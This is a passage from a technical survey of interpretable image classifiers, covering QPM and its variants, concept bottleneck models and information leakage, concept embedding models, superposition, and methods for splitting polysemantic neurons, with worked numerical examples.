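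In the examples that Norrenbrock and colleagues show, QPM's mistakes fit its class descriptions. The model confuses Rottweilers and Dobermans when the head, the only part that distinguishes their descriptions, is hidden or at an awkward angle. The description of the black and tan coonhound includes both breeds' head features, so the model can confuse it with either breed when a photograph shows mainly a head. QPM distinguishes the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird by its red eye, and may choose the wrong one when the eye isn't visible.

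### Measuring whether features are general

Norrenbrock and colleagues use several measures to check that the features and class descriptions are as intended. One of them, Class-Independence, measures how widely each feature's activation is spread across the classes. For each feature, they subtract its lowest activation from all its activations, add up the results over the training photographs, and find the largest share of this total that comes from a single class. The score is 1 minus the average of these shares. It is 0 if every feature fires for only one class, and 0.95 if every feature fires equally for 20 classes.

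Contrastiveness measures whether a feature is clearly on or off. Two bell curves are fitted to each feature's values, and the score is 1 minus the average overlap between the curves. If the curves are equally wide, a score of 74 per cent means that their centres are 2.3 standard deviations apart, and a score of 96 per cent means 4.1.

Structural Grounding compares classes instead of features. CUB-2011's attribute labels give each species a list of 312 numbers, the fraction of its photographs that show each attribute. Norrenbrock and colleagues take the 25 pairs of species with the most similar lists and compute

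Structural Grounding = (sum of the pairs' similarities in the decision layer) / (sum of their similarities in the attribute labels).

Both similarities are cosines. In QPM, the similarity of two classes is the number of features they share divided by five, so it can't exceed 0.8. Random sets of five would share half a feature on average, giving a similarity of 0.1.

| Model | Class-Independence | Contrastiveness | Structural Grounding |
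|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.0 | 74.4 | 34.0 |
| PIP-Net | 75.6 | 99.5 | 6.7 |
| ProtoPool | 96.9 | 76.7 | 13.9 |
| SLDD-Model | 96.2 | 87.2 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 95.5 | 93.0 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 97.0 | 96.0 | 47.9 |

PIP-Net's low Class-Independence confirms that many of its features are close to class detectors. On average, a quarter of a feature's activation comes from one species. But a high score can only show that a feature isn't a class detector, not that it is a concept. The ordinary network has the highest score, although these methods are meant to improve on its features. A feature with nearly the same value for every photograph would score even higher, at 99.5 per cent, without detecting anything.

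QPM's score of 97.0 is slightly too high for features that fire only for the species they are used for. The average feature is used for 20 species, so the largest share of such a feature's activation on any one species would average at least 5 per cent, and the score could be at most 95. At 97.0, the largest share averages only 3 per cent. If every feature were used for exactly 20 species, at least 40 per cent of the activation would fall on species that don't use the feature. Part of this may be weak background activation rather than a clear response to another concept.

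### Which measures together would show a concept

High Contrastiveness excludes features that are nearly constant, and high Class-Independence excludes class detectors. QPM is the only model in the table that scores well on both of these metrics and on Structural Grounding. But a feature that fires for both a cardinal's mask and folding roofs could pass all three tests, because it responds to several classes, it can be clearly on or off, and Structural Grounding depends only on the decision layer, not on what the features detect.

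In their work on MonoQPM, Norrenbrock and colleagues found polysemantic features in QPMs with every network architecture they tested. For example, the red-eye feature for cowbirds also responds to other things on less similar birds. The QPM paper therefore gives no overall score for whether individual features match human concepts.

Testing whether features match human concepts requires concept labels. The Alignment score from Q-SENN is the difference between a feature's average value on photographs with an attribute and its average on photographs without it, divided by the feature's overall average above its minimum. Each feature gets the score of its highest-scoring attribute. On CUB-2011, the average score was 1.0 for the ordinary network, 1.9 for the SLDD-Model and 2.2 for Q-SENN. A concept bottleneck model, which was trained on the labels, reached 3.0.

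Alignment also has a weakness, because it is higher for rare concepts. A feature that is 1 whenever a bird shows an attribute found in a quarter of the photographs, and 0 otherwise, scores 1 / 0.25 = 4. A feature that is 1 for either of two unrelated attributes, each found in a different tenth of the photographs, averages 1 on photographs with the first attribute and 0.11 on the rest. It scores 0.89 / 0.2 = 4.4, which is higher than the first feature's score even though it mixes two concepts.

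Better evidence would combine high Contrastiveness with two checks on one attribute. The feature should be on when the attribute is present, in every class that uses the feature, and off when the attribute is absent, in every class. Class-Independence would then show that the attribute isn't specific to one species. These checks are possible only for labelled attributes.

### CHiQPM: making similar classes differ by one feature

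Two QPM classes are easiest to compare when they share four of their five features, but this is rare. On CUB-2011, only 26 of the 19,900 pairs do (about 0.13 per cent). *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that creates more such pairs. It compares classes by their correlations with the ordinary network's features, takes the most similar pairs (100 for the 200 birds), and requires these to share exactly four features. It then relaxes the requirement so that the solver can exchange some pairs for others, as long as the number of pairs doesn't fall.

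Forcing more pairs of classes to share features can make those features less reliable, because two classes may not have four general concepts in common. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore tune the number of pairs.

The constraint also creates a problem during fine-tuning. For a feature used by the correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the sum of the probabilities of all classes that use the feature, minus 1. Suppose the network gives y a probability of 0.6 and a very similar class 0.399. A feature that only y uses has a gradient of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A feature that both classes use has a gradient of 0.6 + 0.399 − 1 = −0.001, which is 400 times smaller. In a toy example with typical activations from CUB-2011, Norrenbrock and colleagues found a ratio of about 4,000. Nearly all of the gradient goes to the one distinguishing feature, so a red-eye feature learns to respond to anything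 else typical of the bronzed cowbird.

Their remedy is the Feature Grounding Loss:

L_feat = −(average of the five features that y uses − average of the other 45) / max f.

CHiQPM adds a loss that pushes all five of a class's features up equally and the other 45 down. CHiQPM also sets negative feature values to zero. On CUB-2011, adding the loss raised Alignment from 3.0 to 3.8 and cut the share of active features from 39.9 to 22.3 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 85.3 per cent. A plain penalty on large activations raised Alignment only to 3.4.

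On ImageNet, CHiQPM reached 75.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.2 for QPM and 76.1 for the ordinary network. On the birds, Contrastiveness was 99.9 per cent and Structural Grounding rose from 47.9 to 75.0. Part of that rise is automatic, because the constraint requires many pairs of classes to be similar. But the pairs come from the network's own correlations, not the attribute labels, so the score still shows that the chosen species also look alike to people.

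CHiQPM can also return a group of classes when a photograph is unclear. It ranks each class's features by how active they are and returns the classes that share the predicted class's most active features. In a photograph of a bronzed cowbird with a pale eye, the features for a black bird were active but the red-eye feature was not, so the model returned a group of black birds that included the right one. CHiQPM sets the size of the groups with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out labelled photographs to choose a threshold so that the group contains the right class at a chosen rate.

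On the bird data, CHiQPM's groups contained 1.7 species on average when set to include the correct one 90 per cent of the time, and 9.1 when set to 95 per cent. A standard conformal method that ignores the features needed only 1.3 and 2.4. The species in CHiQPM's larger groups had more similar attribute labels.

### DINO-QPM: shared features from a frozen network

QPM and CHiQPM retrain the whole network. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) instead leaves a large pretrained network unchanged. This network, DINOv2, is a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. It produces a list of numbers for each patch of a photograph and another list, the CLS token, for the whole photograph. A small network, the adapter, converts each patch's numbers into new features. DINO-QPM then averages these features over the patches and applies the QPM procedure, with 50 features in total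 and five for each class. Because DINO-QPM ignores the CLS token, it can provide a map for each feature that shows where its value comes from.

One penalty on the averaged features and another on the maps keep the activations sparse. The Plausibility metric is the share of the evidence for the predicted class that falls on or just beside the bird.

On uncropped bird photographs, DINO-QPM was 88.3 per cent accurate, compared with 87.9 for a linear classifier on the CLS token and 82.9 for a QPM based on ResNet-50. Most of the improvement over the older QPM probably comes from DINOv2 itself, since the linear classifier also uses DINOv2 and was nearly as accurate as DINO-QPM. Plausibility was 95.0 per cent for DINO-QPM, 42.6 for the linear classifier and 82.9 for the older QPM. A version of DINO-QPM with 40 features in total and four per class was just as accurate.

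Plausibility also needs a second check, because a model can score well even when its maps have no direct connection to the feature values that determine the class. Zimmermann and colleagues tried a variant that computes its features from the CLS token and draws its maps separately from the patches, and it scored up to 99.2 per cent.

The result depends strongly on the pretrained network. With the original DINO, accuracy fell to 37.1 per cent, and with a larger DINOv2 it reached 86.5 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that in both cases the patches contain too little information about the whole photograph.

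DINO-QPM's features scored 100 per cent on Contrastiveness. They scored 93.7 per cent on Class-Independence, well below the 98.8 per cent of the same network before the QPM step. The lower score is more reassuring here, because each feature serves 20 species, and features that fire only for the species that use them can score at most 95 per cent. DINO-QPM is just under that limit, while the ResNet-50 QPM exceeds it at 96.8 per cent.

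## How training for prediction shapes concepts

A limit on the number of features forces classes to share them, and QPM's optimisation determines which classes share which features. Fine-tuning with a classification loss then shapes what each shared feature responds to, and that loss contains no term for concepts.

### What the loss rewards in a shared feature

Let Y_d be the set of classes that use feature d in a 0/1 decision layer, as in CHiQPM's fine-tuning. On photographs of these classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the feature is the sum of the probabilities of the classes in Y_d, minus 1. This is never positive, so training raises the feature. On all other photographs, the gradient is the same sum without subtracting 1, which is never negative, so training lowers the feature. Both gradients depend only on which classes are in Y_d and their current probabilities.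 Training therefore favors any feature that is high for the classes in Y_d and low for the rest, regardless of what activates it.

Norrenbrock and colleagues describe two kinds of feature that would do this. One is a class detector:

f_d ∝ max_{y in Y_d} P(y|x).

Here the earlier layers already recognise each assigned species, and the feature fires if any of them looks likely. The other is a concept detector:

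f_d ∝ max_{c in C_d} P(c|x),

where C_d is the set of concepts that the feature responds to, and every class in Y_d has at least one of them. The maximum works like the word "or". QPM's features tend to be clearly on or off, so a single concept from the set is enough to turn the feature on.

Norrenbrock and colleagues expect training to favour concept detectors over class detectors, because a red eye is simpler to detect than a species and a few concepts can cover all the assigned classes when those classes are similar. This argument is intuitive but unproven. A photograph that hides the bird's head but shows enough plumage to identify the species would help distinguish the two kinds of detector, since a class detector would stay on and a red-eye detector would turn off. QPM confuses the two cowbirds when the eye isn't visible, which suggests a concept detector in that case.

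The formula for a concept detector does not limit C_d to one concept. In the four-class example with repainted cars, the mask-or-roof feature was high for exactly the two classes that used it, so training created no pressure to change it.

The loss can favour a mixture over a single concept. Suppose a feature raises the scores of six species with red eyes, but not the score of a seventh species that also has them. A pure red-eye detector fires on photographs of the seventh species and adds one point to the score of each of the six. If the six have a combined probability of 0.2 on such a photograph, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature is 0.2, so training pushes the feature down. A feature that combines two narrower patterns, each found in three of the six species but not in the seventh, avoids this gradient. The gradient shrinks as the six become less likely, so a pure detector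 can also survive.

QPM aims for one concept per feature, and it supports this by assigning features to classes that already activate them. But on ImageNet, each feature is assigned to 100 classes on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that no person could name one concept equally important to 100 classes, so such a feature would look polysemantic even if the network treated all the inputs that activate it as the same thing.

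### How the task affects sharing

The argument for concept detectors is weakest when there are few classes. A network with ten classes and plenty of features can have a separate detector for each class, and training doesn't require a feature that serves only one class to detect anything more general. This fits the results of an earlier model that learned its own concepts, which were specific to single classes on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and shared between classes on ImageNet (a thousand). The two datasets also differ in image size and variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

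The task affects methods that use concept labels too. Kazhdan and colleagues compared such methods with unsupervised disentanglement in 2021 and found that both could be sensitive to the particular classification or regression task. The same photographs can therefore yield different concepts when the model is trained to predict different labels. For example, if all the red birds in a dataset belong to one species, a feature for red helps identify only that species, and it may be useless for sorting the birds by family.

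### Concept bottleneck models

Concept labels seem to remove this freedom. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues presented in 2020, has two parts. A concept encoder g turns the photograph x into one value per labelled concept, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f uses only those values to predict the label, ŷ = f(ĉ). A person can read the values and correct them, and researchers call such a correction an intervention. If the model misses a crest, the person sets "crest" to 1 and f computes a new answer.

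Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. L_c is the loss for the concepts, and L_y is the loss for the class.

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concepts, by minimising L_c(g(x), c) and L_y(f(c), y) separately.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions by minimising L_y(f(g(x)), y).
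- Joint training fits both together by minimising λ L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).

When λ = 0, joint training does not use the concept labels and produces an ordinary network. Concept values can be soft (probabilities between 0 and 1) or hard (rounded to 0 or 1).

The labels themselves can still reward class detectors. The version of CUB-2011 that Koh and colleagues prepared keeps 112 of the 312 attributes and gives every species its own fixed profile. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how a majority vote over the photographs of a species replaces the labels of the single photographs. A cardinal with its head hidden therefore still has the label "crest". Since the label now depends only on the species, the best possible prediction is

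P(crest|x) = Σ P(y|x), summed over the species with crests.

This is effectively a class detector. A network can reach high concept accuracy on these labels by recognising the species and outputting that species' concept profile.

Correlated concepts cause a similar problem. If crests and red plumage are either both present or both absent in 95 per cent of the photographs, a network that detects only red and reports it for both concepts is 95 per cent accurate on crests. Test photographs with the same correlation won't reveal the substitution. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, examined correlations in CUB-2011 and in a dataset of German traffic signs, then studied their effects more closely on synthetic images of 3D shapes. High correlation increased the risk that a model couldn't distinguish the concepts. Simple changes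 to the loss weighting showed promising first results in reducing this problem, which suggests that at least some of the confusion comes from training and not from the images.

### Information beyond the concept

Even a model that predicts every concept correctly can pass extra information through the concept values. In an extreme example, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a CBM to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd, using equal numbers of odd and even digits. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed all the 4s and 5s from the training and test images. Both concepts were then always false, so a predictor using the correct concept values could only guess.

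Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept encoder first, without reference to the odd-or-even task, and then trained a label predictor on its soft values. The predictor was right 69 per cent of the time. The soft values helped because the encoder has to give each digit some probability of being a 4, and a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The "is a 4" values roughly preserved the order of the images along their first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most (correlation −0.72). That component alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. The same effect appeared with meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries in the space of images, and it grew with the number of these concepts.

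Mutual information makes the definition precise. Write C for the true concept, Ĉ for the model's value and Y for the class. Following Parisini and colleagues, task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y),

that is, when the model's value reveals more about the class than the true concept does. In the digit example, I(C;Y) is zero for both concepts. To be right 69 per cent of the time on a balanced yes-or-no question, the predictor needs at least 0.11 bits, so the two soft values together must provide that much. Leakage between concepts has a matching definition, I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).

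A small example shows why concept accuracy doesn't detect leakage. Suppose four kinds of bird photograph are equally common, and the class is 1 if the bird has a crest or is red. The table gives two possible sets of values for the crest concept.

| Photograph | True crest | Class | Clean value | Leaky value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crest and red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| crest only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
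| red only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both sets classify the crest correctly in every photograph. The true crest label provides 0.31 bits of information about the class. The leaky value provides the full 0.81 bits needed to determine the class, because 0.1 occurs only for class 0. It also provides half a bit about redness, although crest and redness are independent. Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs on a task of this form and found that, with a weak concept loss (λ = 0.01), the values for the first concept were distributed more like the class than like the concept.

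An explanation based on the leaky value would mislead people who use it. A reader who sees that "crest" alone separates the classes would conclude that redness is irrelevant. Someone who corrected the crest value from 0.4 to 0, because the bird has no crest, would also remove the evidence of red plumage and might make a correct prediction wrong.

### Missing concepts and the weight of the concept loss

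Leakage increases when the labelled concepts are insufficient for the task. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset from three independent quantities, where the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. They gave the model concept labels for only two. If both or neither of these are positive, the answer is known, but otherwise it depends on the third quantity and a predictor can only guess. A randomly chosen positive case and a randomly chosen negative case both fall into this uncertain group a quarter of the time, and guessing misranks half of those pairs on average, so the best possible AUC from the two true concepts is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. A network trained on the true labels reached exactly this. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, because each of its two concept values also carried information about the third quantity.

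They then gave the CBM an extra unlabelled unit to hold the missing concept. The unit didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes held information about the labelled concepts instead. The values for labelled concepts stayed impure, and some impurity remained even when all three concepts had labels.

Accuracy can be much higher with soft concept values than with hard ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an average accuracy on the AmbiguousBlobs dataset of 99.5 per cent with soft concepts and 48.6 per cent with hard ones.

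Ragkousis and Parbhoo's results show how the training method matters. Their digits have concepts for properties such as thickness, length and slant, each sorted into small, medium and large. These concepts don't fully identify a digit. For CUB-2011, they kept only 45 of the 112 attributes. The table gives class and concept accuracy, and all results use the same type of neural label predictor.

| Training | Digits: class | Digits: concepts | Birds: class | Birds: concepts |
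|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 46.3 | 89.9 | 56.1 | 94.8 |
| Sequential, soft | 52.3 | 89.9 | 65.2 | 94.8 |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.1 | 90.6 | 64.1 | 95.0 |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 95.0 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 94.8 |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 72.3 | 94.2 |
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | – | 84.4 | – |

On the digits, lowering λ from 100 to 1 raised class accuracy by 39 percentage points while concept accuracy fell by less than three, so more accurate concept predictions can't explain the rise. On the birds, sequential training added nine points with the same concept encoder as the hard model, so the gain came from using the encoder's unrounded values.

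Rounding the values stops most leakage but not necessarily all of it. Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained CBMs as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts can capture more about the images than one might expect. These positions are compatible because hard values can contain extra information without the label predictor using it. For example, if the encoder wrongly predicts crests on most sparrows, a hard crest value can reveal the species through that mistake. But a label predictor trained only on true concepts isn't trained on those mistakes, so it can't learn to exploit them.

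### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models give each concept more room than a single number. For every photograph and every concept i, the model computes two vectors, ĉ_i⁺ for "present" and ĉ_i⁻ for "absent", and a probability ĉ_i. The label predictor receives the blend

ĉ_i ĉ_i⁺ + (1 − ĉ_i) ĉ_i⁻.

To intervene, a person sets the concept probability ĉ_i to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training randomly replaces some of the predicted probabilities with the true concept labels so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

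These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. Both vectors depend on the photograph, though, and the only constraint on them is that they must be useful for predicting the concept. Two birds with crests might have the vectors (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.8). If the first number is enough to show that there is a crest, the second can carry information about the wings. An intervention on "crest" leaves the second number in place. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the extra information about the class is the main source of the models' accuracy, and that the models favour accuracy over interpretability. They also found leakage between concepts.

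### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the quantity

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the class. They train one classifier to predict the class from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's values together. The difference between their losses estimates the leakage. When Ĉ determines C, as in the crest table, this equals I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y), which is 0.5 bits there. When the model predicts concepts poorly, the two measures differ. A value that loses information about its own concept and gains other information about the class can have no excess in I(Ĉ;Y), yet I(Y;Ĉ|C) is still positive.

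Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on synthetic data at 30 levels of leakage. The estimates mostly fell as the true leakage fell, but their quality depended on the classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the steadiest estimates. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true leakage cannot be negative. In a further synthetic-data test with jointly trained CBMs, leakage fell as λ rose. The estimate has not been tested on photographs.

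Parisini and colleagues instead give separate scores for task leakage and leakage between concepts. They report that both scores strongly predict how models behave under interventions, and do so better than earlier measures, including one from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' work on impurity scores. They trace leakage to four main causes: concept values with too much capacity, missing concepts, too little weight on the concept loss, and a label predictor of the wrong form. For instance, a linear predictor can't compute "exactly one of crest and red" from two clean values, so distorting the values during training can reduce its error.

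Ragkousis and Parbhoo locate leakage in specific decisions. They train a decision tree on the true, hard concepts. At each leaf, they let a new tree use the soft values of the concepts already on the path. The hard tree had stopped there, so they attribute any further split to leaked information and measure the leakage by how much the split reduces uncertainty about the class.

In the bird example, the hard tree can't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers with the available concepts, but the soft tree can, by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern is above 70 per cent. In a version with only the digits 6, 8 and 9, one path ended with 45 per cent accuracy. A split on the soft value of "large length" raised this to 58 per cent and provided 0.23 bits of information. A split at the same place using values from a jointly trained encoder raised accuracy to 81 per cent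 and provided 0.97 bits.

The method also limits leakage, because the upper part of the tree uses only hard concepts, but this lowers accuracy. On CUB-2011, the combined tree reached 47.4 per cent, hardly more than the hard tree's 46.5, while a tree that used soft values everywhere reached 55.6.

### Restricting a value to its concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the design. The concept loss makes sure that unit z_j contains enough information to predict concept j but doesn't limit what else it contains, so a unit could encode the whole photograph and still predict its concept perfectly.

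Their remedy adds an information bottleneck, which penalizes I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information that unit z_j holds about the photograph beyond what the concept explains. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All crested birds should therefore get the same value. Random noise added to the units during training also blurs small differences between these birds' values. In the crest table, the penalty would push 0.4 and 0.1 together, and the information about red plumage would disappear.

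To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes unlabelled and measured what share of the uncertainty about them was removed by the units, beyond what the labelled concepts revealed. The table compares an ordinary CBM with the strongest version of the penalty. The first two datasets show simple objects whose properties vary in a controlled way, and the last contains animal photographs.

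| Dataset | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, penalty | Class accuracy, CBM | Class accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB-2011 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the controlled images, the penalty removed all the leakage. It also removed most of the accuracy, because the labelled concepts predict the object's shape poorly. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard that loss as a fault, because the CBM's near-perfect accuracy came from information it wasn't supposed to use. On the photographs, concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent on CUB-2011.

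The remedy worked much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, 95 per cent of the measured leakage remained, and on CUB-2011 the reduction was not much larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on varied images. The penalty did make interventions more useful. In ordinary CBMs, correcting several concepts could increase the error, whereas the models with the penalty improved as people corrected more concepts.

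### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If no one has labelled "scales", a model restricted to labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Some information about the class must then reach the label predictor by another route, or the model will be too inaccurate to use.

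He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation can be divided into a concept part C̄_i and a residual part R_i that meet two conditions. With R for all the residual parts together, they are:

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual parts contain everything in the photograph that helps to predict the class and is missing from the labelled concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y;C̄_i|R_i, Ĉ_₋i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_₋i), where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". What a concept contributes to the class sits in its own concept part.

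A single soft value per concept can't easily satisfy these conditions, because an intervention overwrites the concept and the extra information together. Benign leakage needs separate space, such as the vectors of an embedding model or a group of unlabelled units. The label predictor also has to use the concept parts. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on the class prediction made with all concepts set to their true values.

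He tested the idea on CUB-2011 with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, trained with the extra loss, had 500 unlabelled units beside its 22 concept units. It reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 for an independently trained CBM, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. It also improved when people corrected its concepts. Without the extra loss, several leaky models gained almost nothing from corrections, so leakage alone does not make a model easy to correct.

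Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each class in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts in both, close to the 4.5 found for two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. He takes this as a sign that the leaky model uses concepts much as the clean one does, and asks why only the clean one should count as interpretable.

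The evidence supports his claim about interventions better than his claim about explanations. The two models differ by 26 percentage points in accuracy, and the 500 unlabelled units are the obvious source of the difference. For many photographs, the right answer probably depends on information that the concepts don't describe, which can happen even when the concepts have large weights. If five active concepts have weights of 2 and 500 active unlabelled units have weights of 0.05, the concepts contribute a total of 10 and the unlabelled units contribute 25.

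Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a clean model can't fully explain its predictions either. It can't fully show why a bird belongs to its species, but anyone can recompute the model's decision from the 22 concept probabilities and the weights. A model with benign leakage makes more accurate decisions and only partly explains them. It may be the better choice for someone who mainly wants to correct mistakes, but someone who needs to know what the decision depended on still has 500 unexplained numbers, like the unlabelled axis that mattered most in the skin-lesion network.

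One of his experiments also shows that the task loss can align features with concepts if the training procedure changes. He took an ordinary network, chose 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer and, during training, replaced their values with the true concept labels when computing the extra loss. No loss term measured how well the neurons predicted the concepts, but they learned to predict them with an average AUC of 0.81, and the network's answers improved when people set the neurons by hand. Once the label predictor uses a neuron's value as the crest label, the simplest way for the earlier layers to reduce the loss is to produce that value there. The neurons did not form a bottleneck, however, so the rest of the layer could also encode the same concepts.

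## Dense representations and ways to separate them

Most networks have neither a bottleneck of labelled concepts nor a limit on how many features a class can use. If such a network also detects more concepts than it has features, it can store them all only in superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small models where they had defined every concept themselves.

### Three concepts on two features

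Suppose a layer has two features and has to store three concepts: crest, red and wheel. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

w_crest = (1, 0), w_red = (−0.5, 0.87), w_wheel = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each vector has length 1, and any two have an inner product of −0.5. For each photograph, the layer adds the vectors of the concepts present. Neither feature stands for a single concept, because the first is 1 for a crest and −0.5 for red or a wheel, and the second is positive for red and negative for a wheel.

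A later layer can still read off each concept by taking the inner product of the features with that concept's vector. In a large layer, such a readout typically uses nearly all the features. A ReLU, the common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes some of the interference:

| Concepts present | Features | Readout (crest, red, wheel) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| crest | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
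| crest and red | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the readout is exact. With two, it gives the right concepts at half their strength. With all three, the vectors cancel, so later layers receive the same input as they would from a photograph with none of the concepts.

The ReLU is essential because without it, a photograph with only a crest would give wrong readings of −0.5 for the other two concepts. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains from storing more concepts than it has features, because the interference always increases the error by at least as much as storing the extra concept reduces it.

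### Why sparsity makes the overlap tolerable

Suppose each concept is present in a fraction p of the photographs, independently of the others. The squared error of the readout is 0 when at most one concept is present, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are. The average error is therefore

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p).

The layer could instead store crest and red on separate features and always output the average, p, for wheel, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). The two arrangements have equal error at p = 1/3. If each concept appears in 5 per cent of the photographs, the overlapping arrangement has an error of 0.004, against 0.048 for dropping wheel. If each appears in half of them, overlapping is worse, at 0.56 against 0.25.

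Larger layers have room for more concepts because the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of features. Two random directions in a layer with 2,048 features typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. If 20 other concepts are present at strength 1, their overlaps typically disturb the readout of a concept by about 0.1. With 500 present, the disturbance is about 0.5, half the size of a real signal.

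Networks can learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two features and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

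The arrangement also depends on which concepts occur together. Concepts that tend to appear together get directions at right angles if there is room. Otherwise their directions lie side by side or merge into one. Concepts that never appear together tend to get opposite directions, since they can't interfere with each other in the same photograph. Crest and wheel would be good candidates.

In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, which had ten features and two groups of ten concepts, concepts in the same group always occurred together and barely interfered with each other. Norrenbrock and colleagues suspect that a feature in QPM similarly has one meaning among classes that resemble each other and different meanings elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of their toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

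### Splitting a neuron by its top photographs

When a neuron responds to several concepts, its strongest photographs often fall into visibly different groups. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, use these groups to find a separate direction for each concept. Unlike the concept vectors that researchers compute from labelled photographs, these need no concept labels. The method has four steps:

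1. Choose the 100 photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. Measure the distance between their activations across the whole layer, and keep merging the closest groups until the next merge would exceed a chosen distance, d_max.
3. Use k-means, a standard clustering method, to form the same number of groups. Remove outliers and any group with fewer than five photographs.
4. Average the activations in each remaining group and scale the result to length 1.

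The method was applied to a late, 2,048-feature layer of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. One neuron fired most for peacocks and vans, and the method gave it two concept vectors. It also separated apples from sports scenes, and toilet rolls from the faces of one breed of dog. The method gave only one vector to a neuron that responded to many kinds of elliptical shapes.

The distance d_max determines how fine-grained the concepts are. For a neuron that responds to underwater scenes, settings between about 14 and 17 separate scuba divers from general scenes such as coral, while higher settings merge them. O'Mahony and colleagues used 15 but leave the choice to the user. They suggest that concepts may vary continuously in feature space instead of having sharp boundaries.

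The new vectors can still overlap heavily. Suppose peacock photographs average (10, 7.5, 0.5) on three features and van photographs average (10, 0.5, 7.5), where the first feature is the shared neuron. Scaled to length 1, the concept vectors are (0.80, 0.60, 0.04) and (0.80, 0.04, 0.60), with a cosine similarity of 0.69. An average peacock photograph scores 12.5 on the peacock vector, and an average van photograph scores 8.6. The vector ranks the photographs correctly, but most of each score comes from the shared neuron.

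In one study, all eight participants spotted the odd photograph out in sets drawn from the strongest examples of each vector, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97 per cent of the time. This suggests that the strongest examples are coherent, but the study didn't test weaker activations. O'Mahony and colleagues also found that photographs matched their concept vector much more closely than they matched the neuron's axis, which is nearly guaranteed because each vector is the average of those photographs' activations.

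### Clustering by what made the neuron fire

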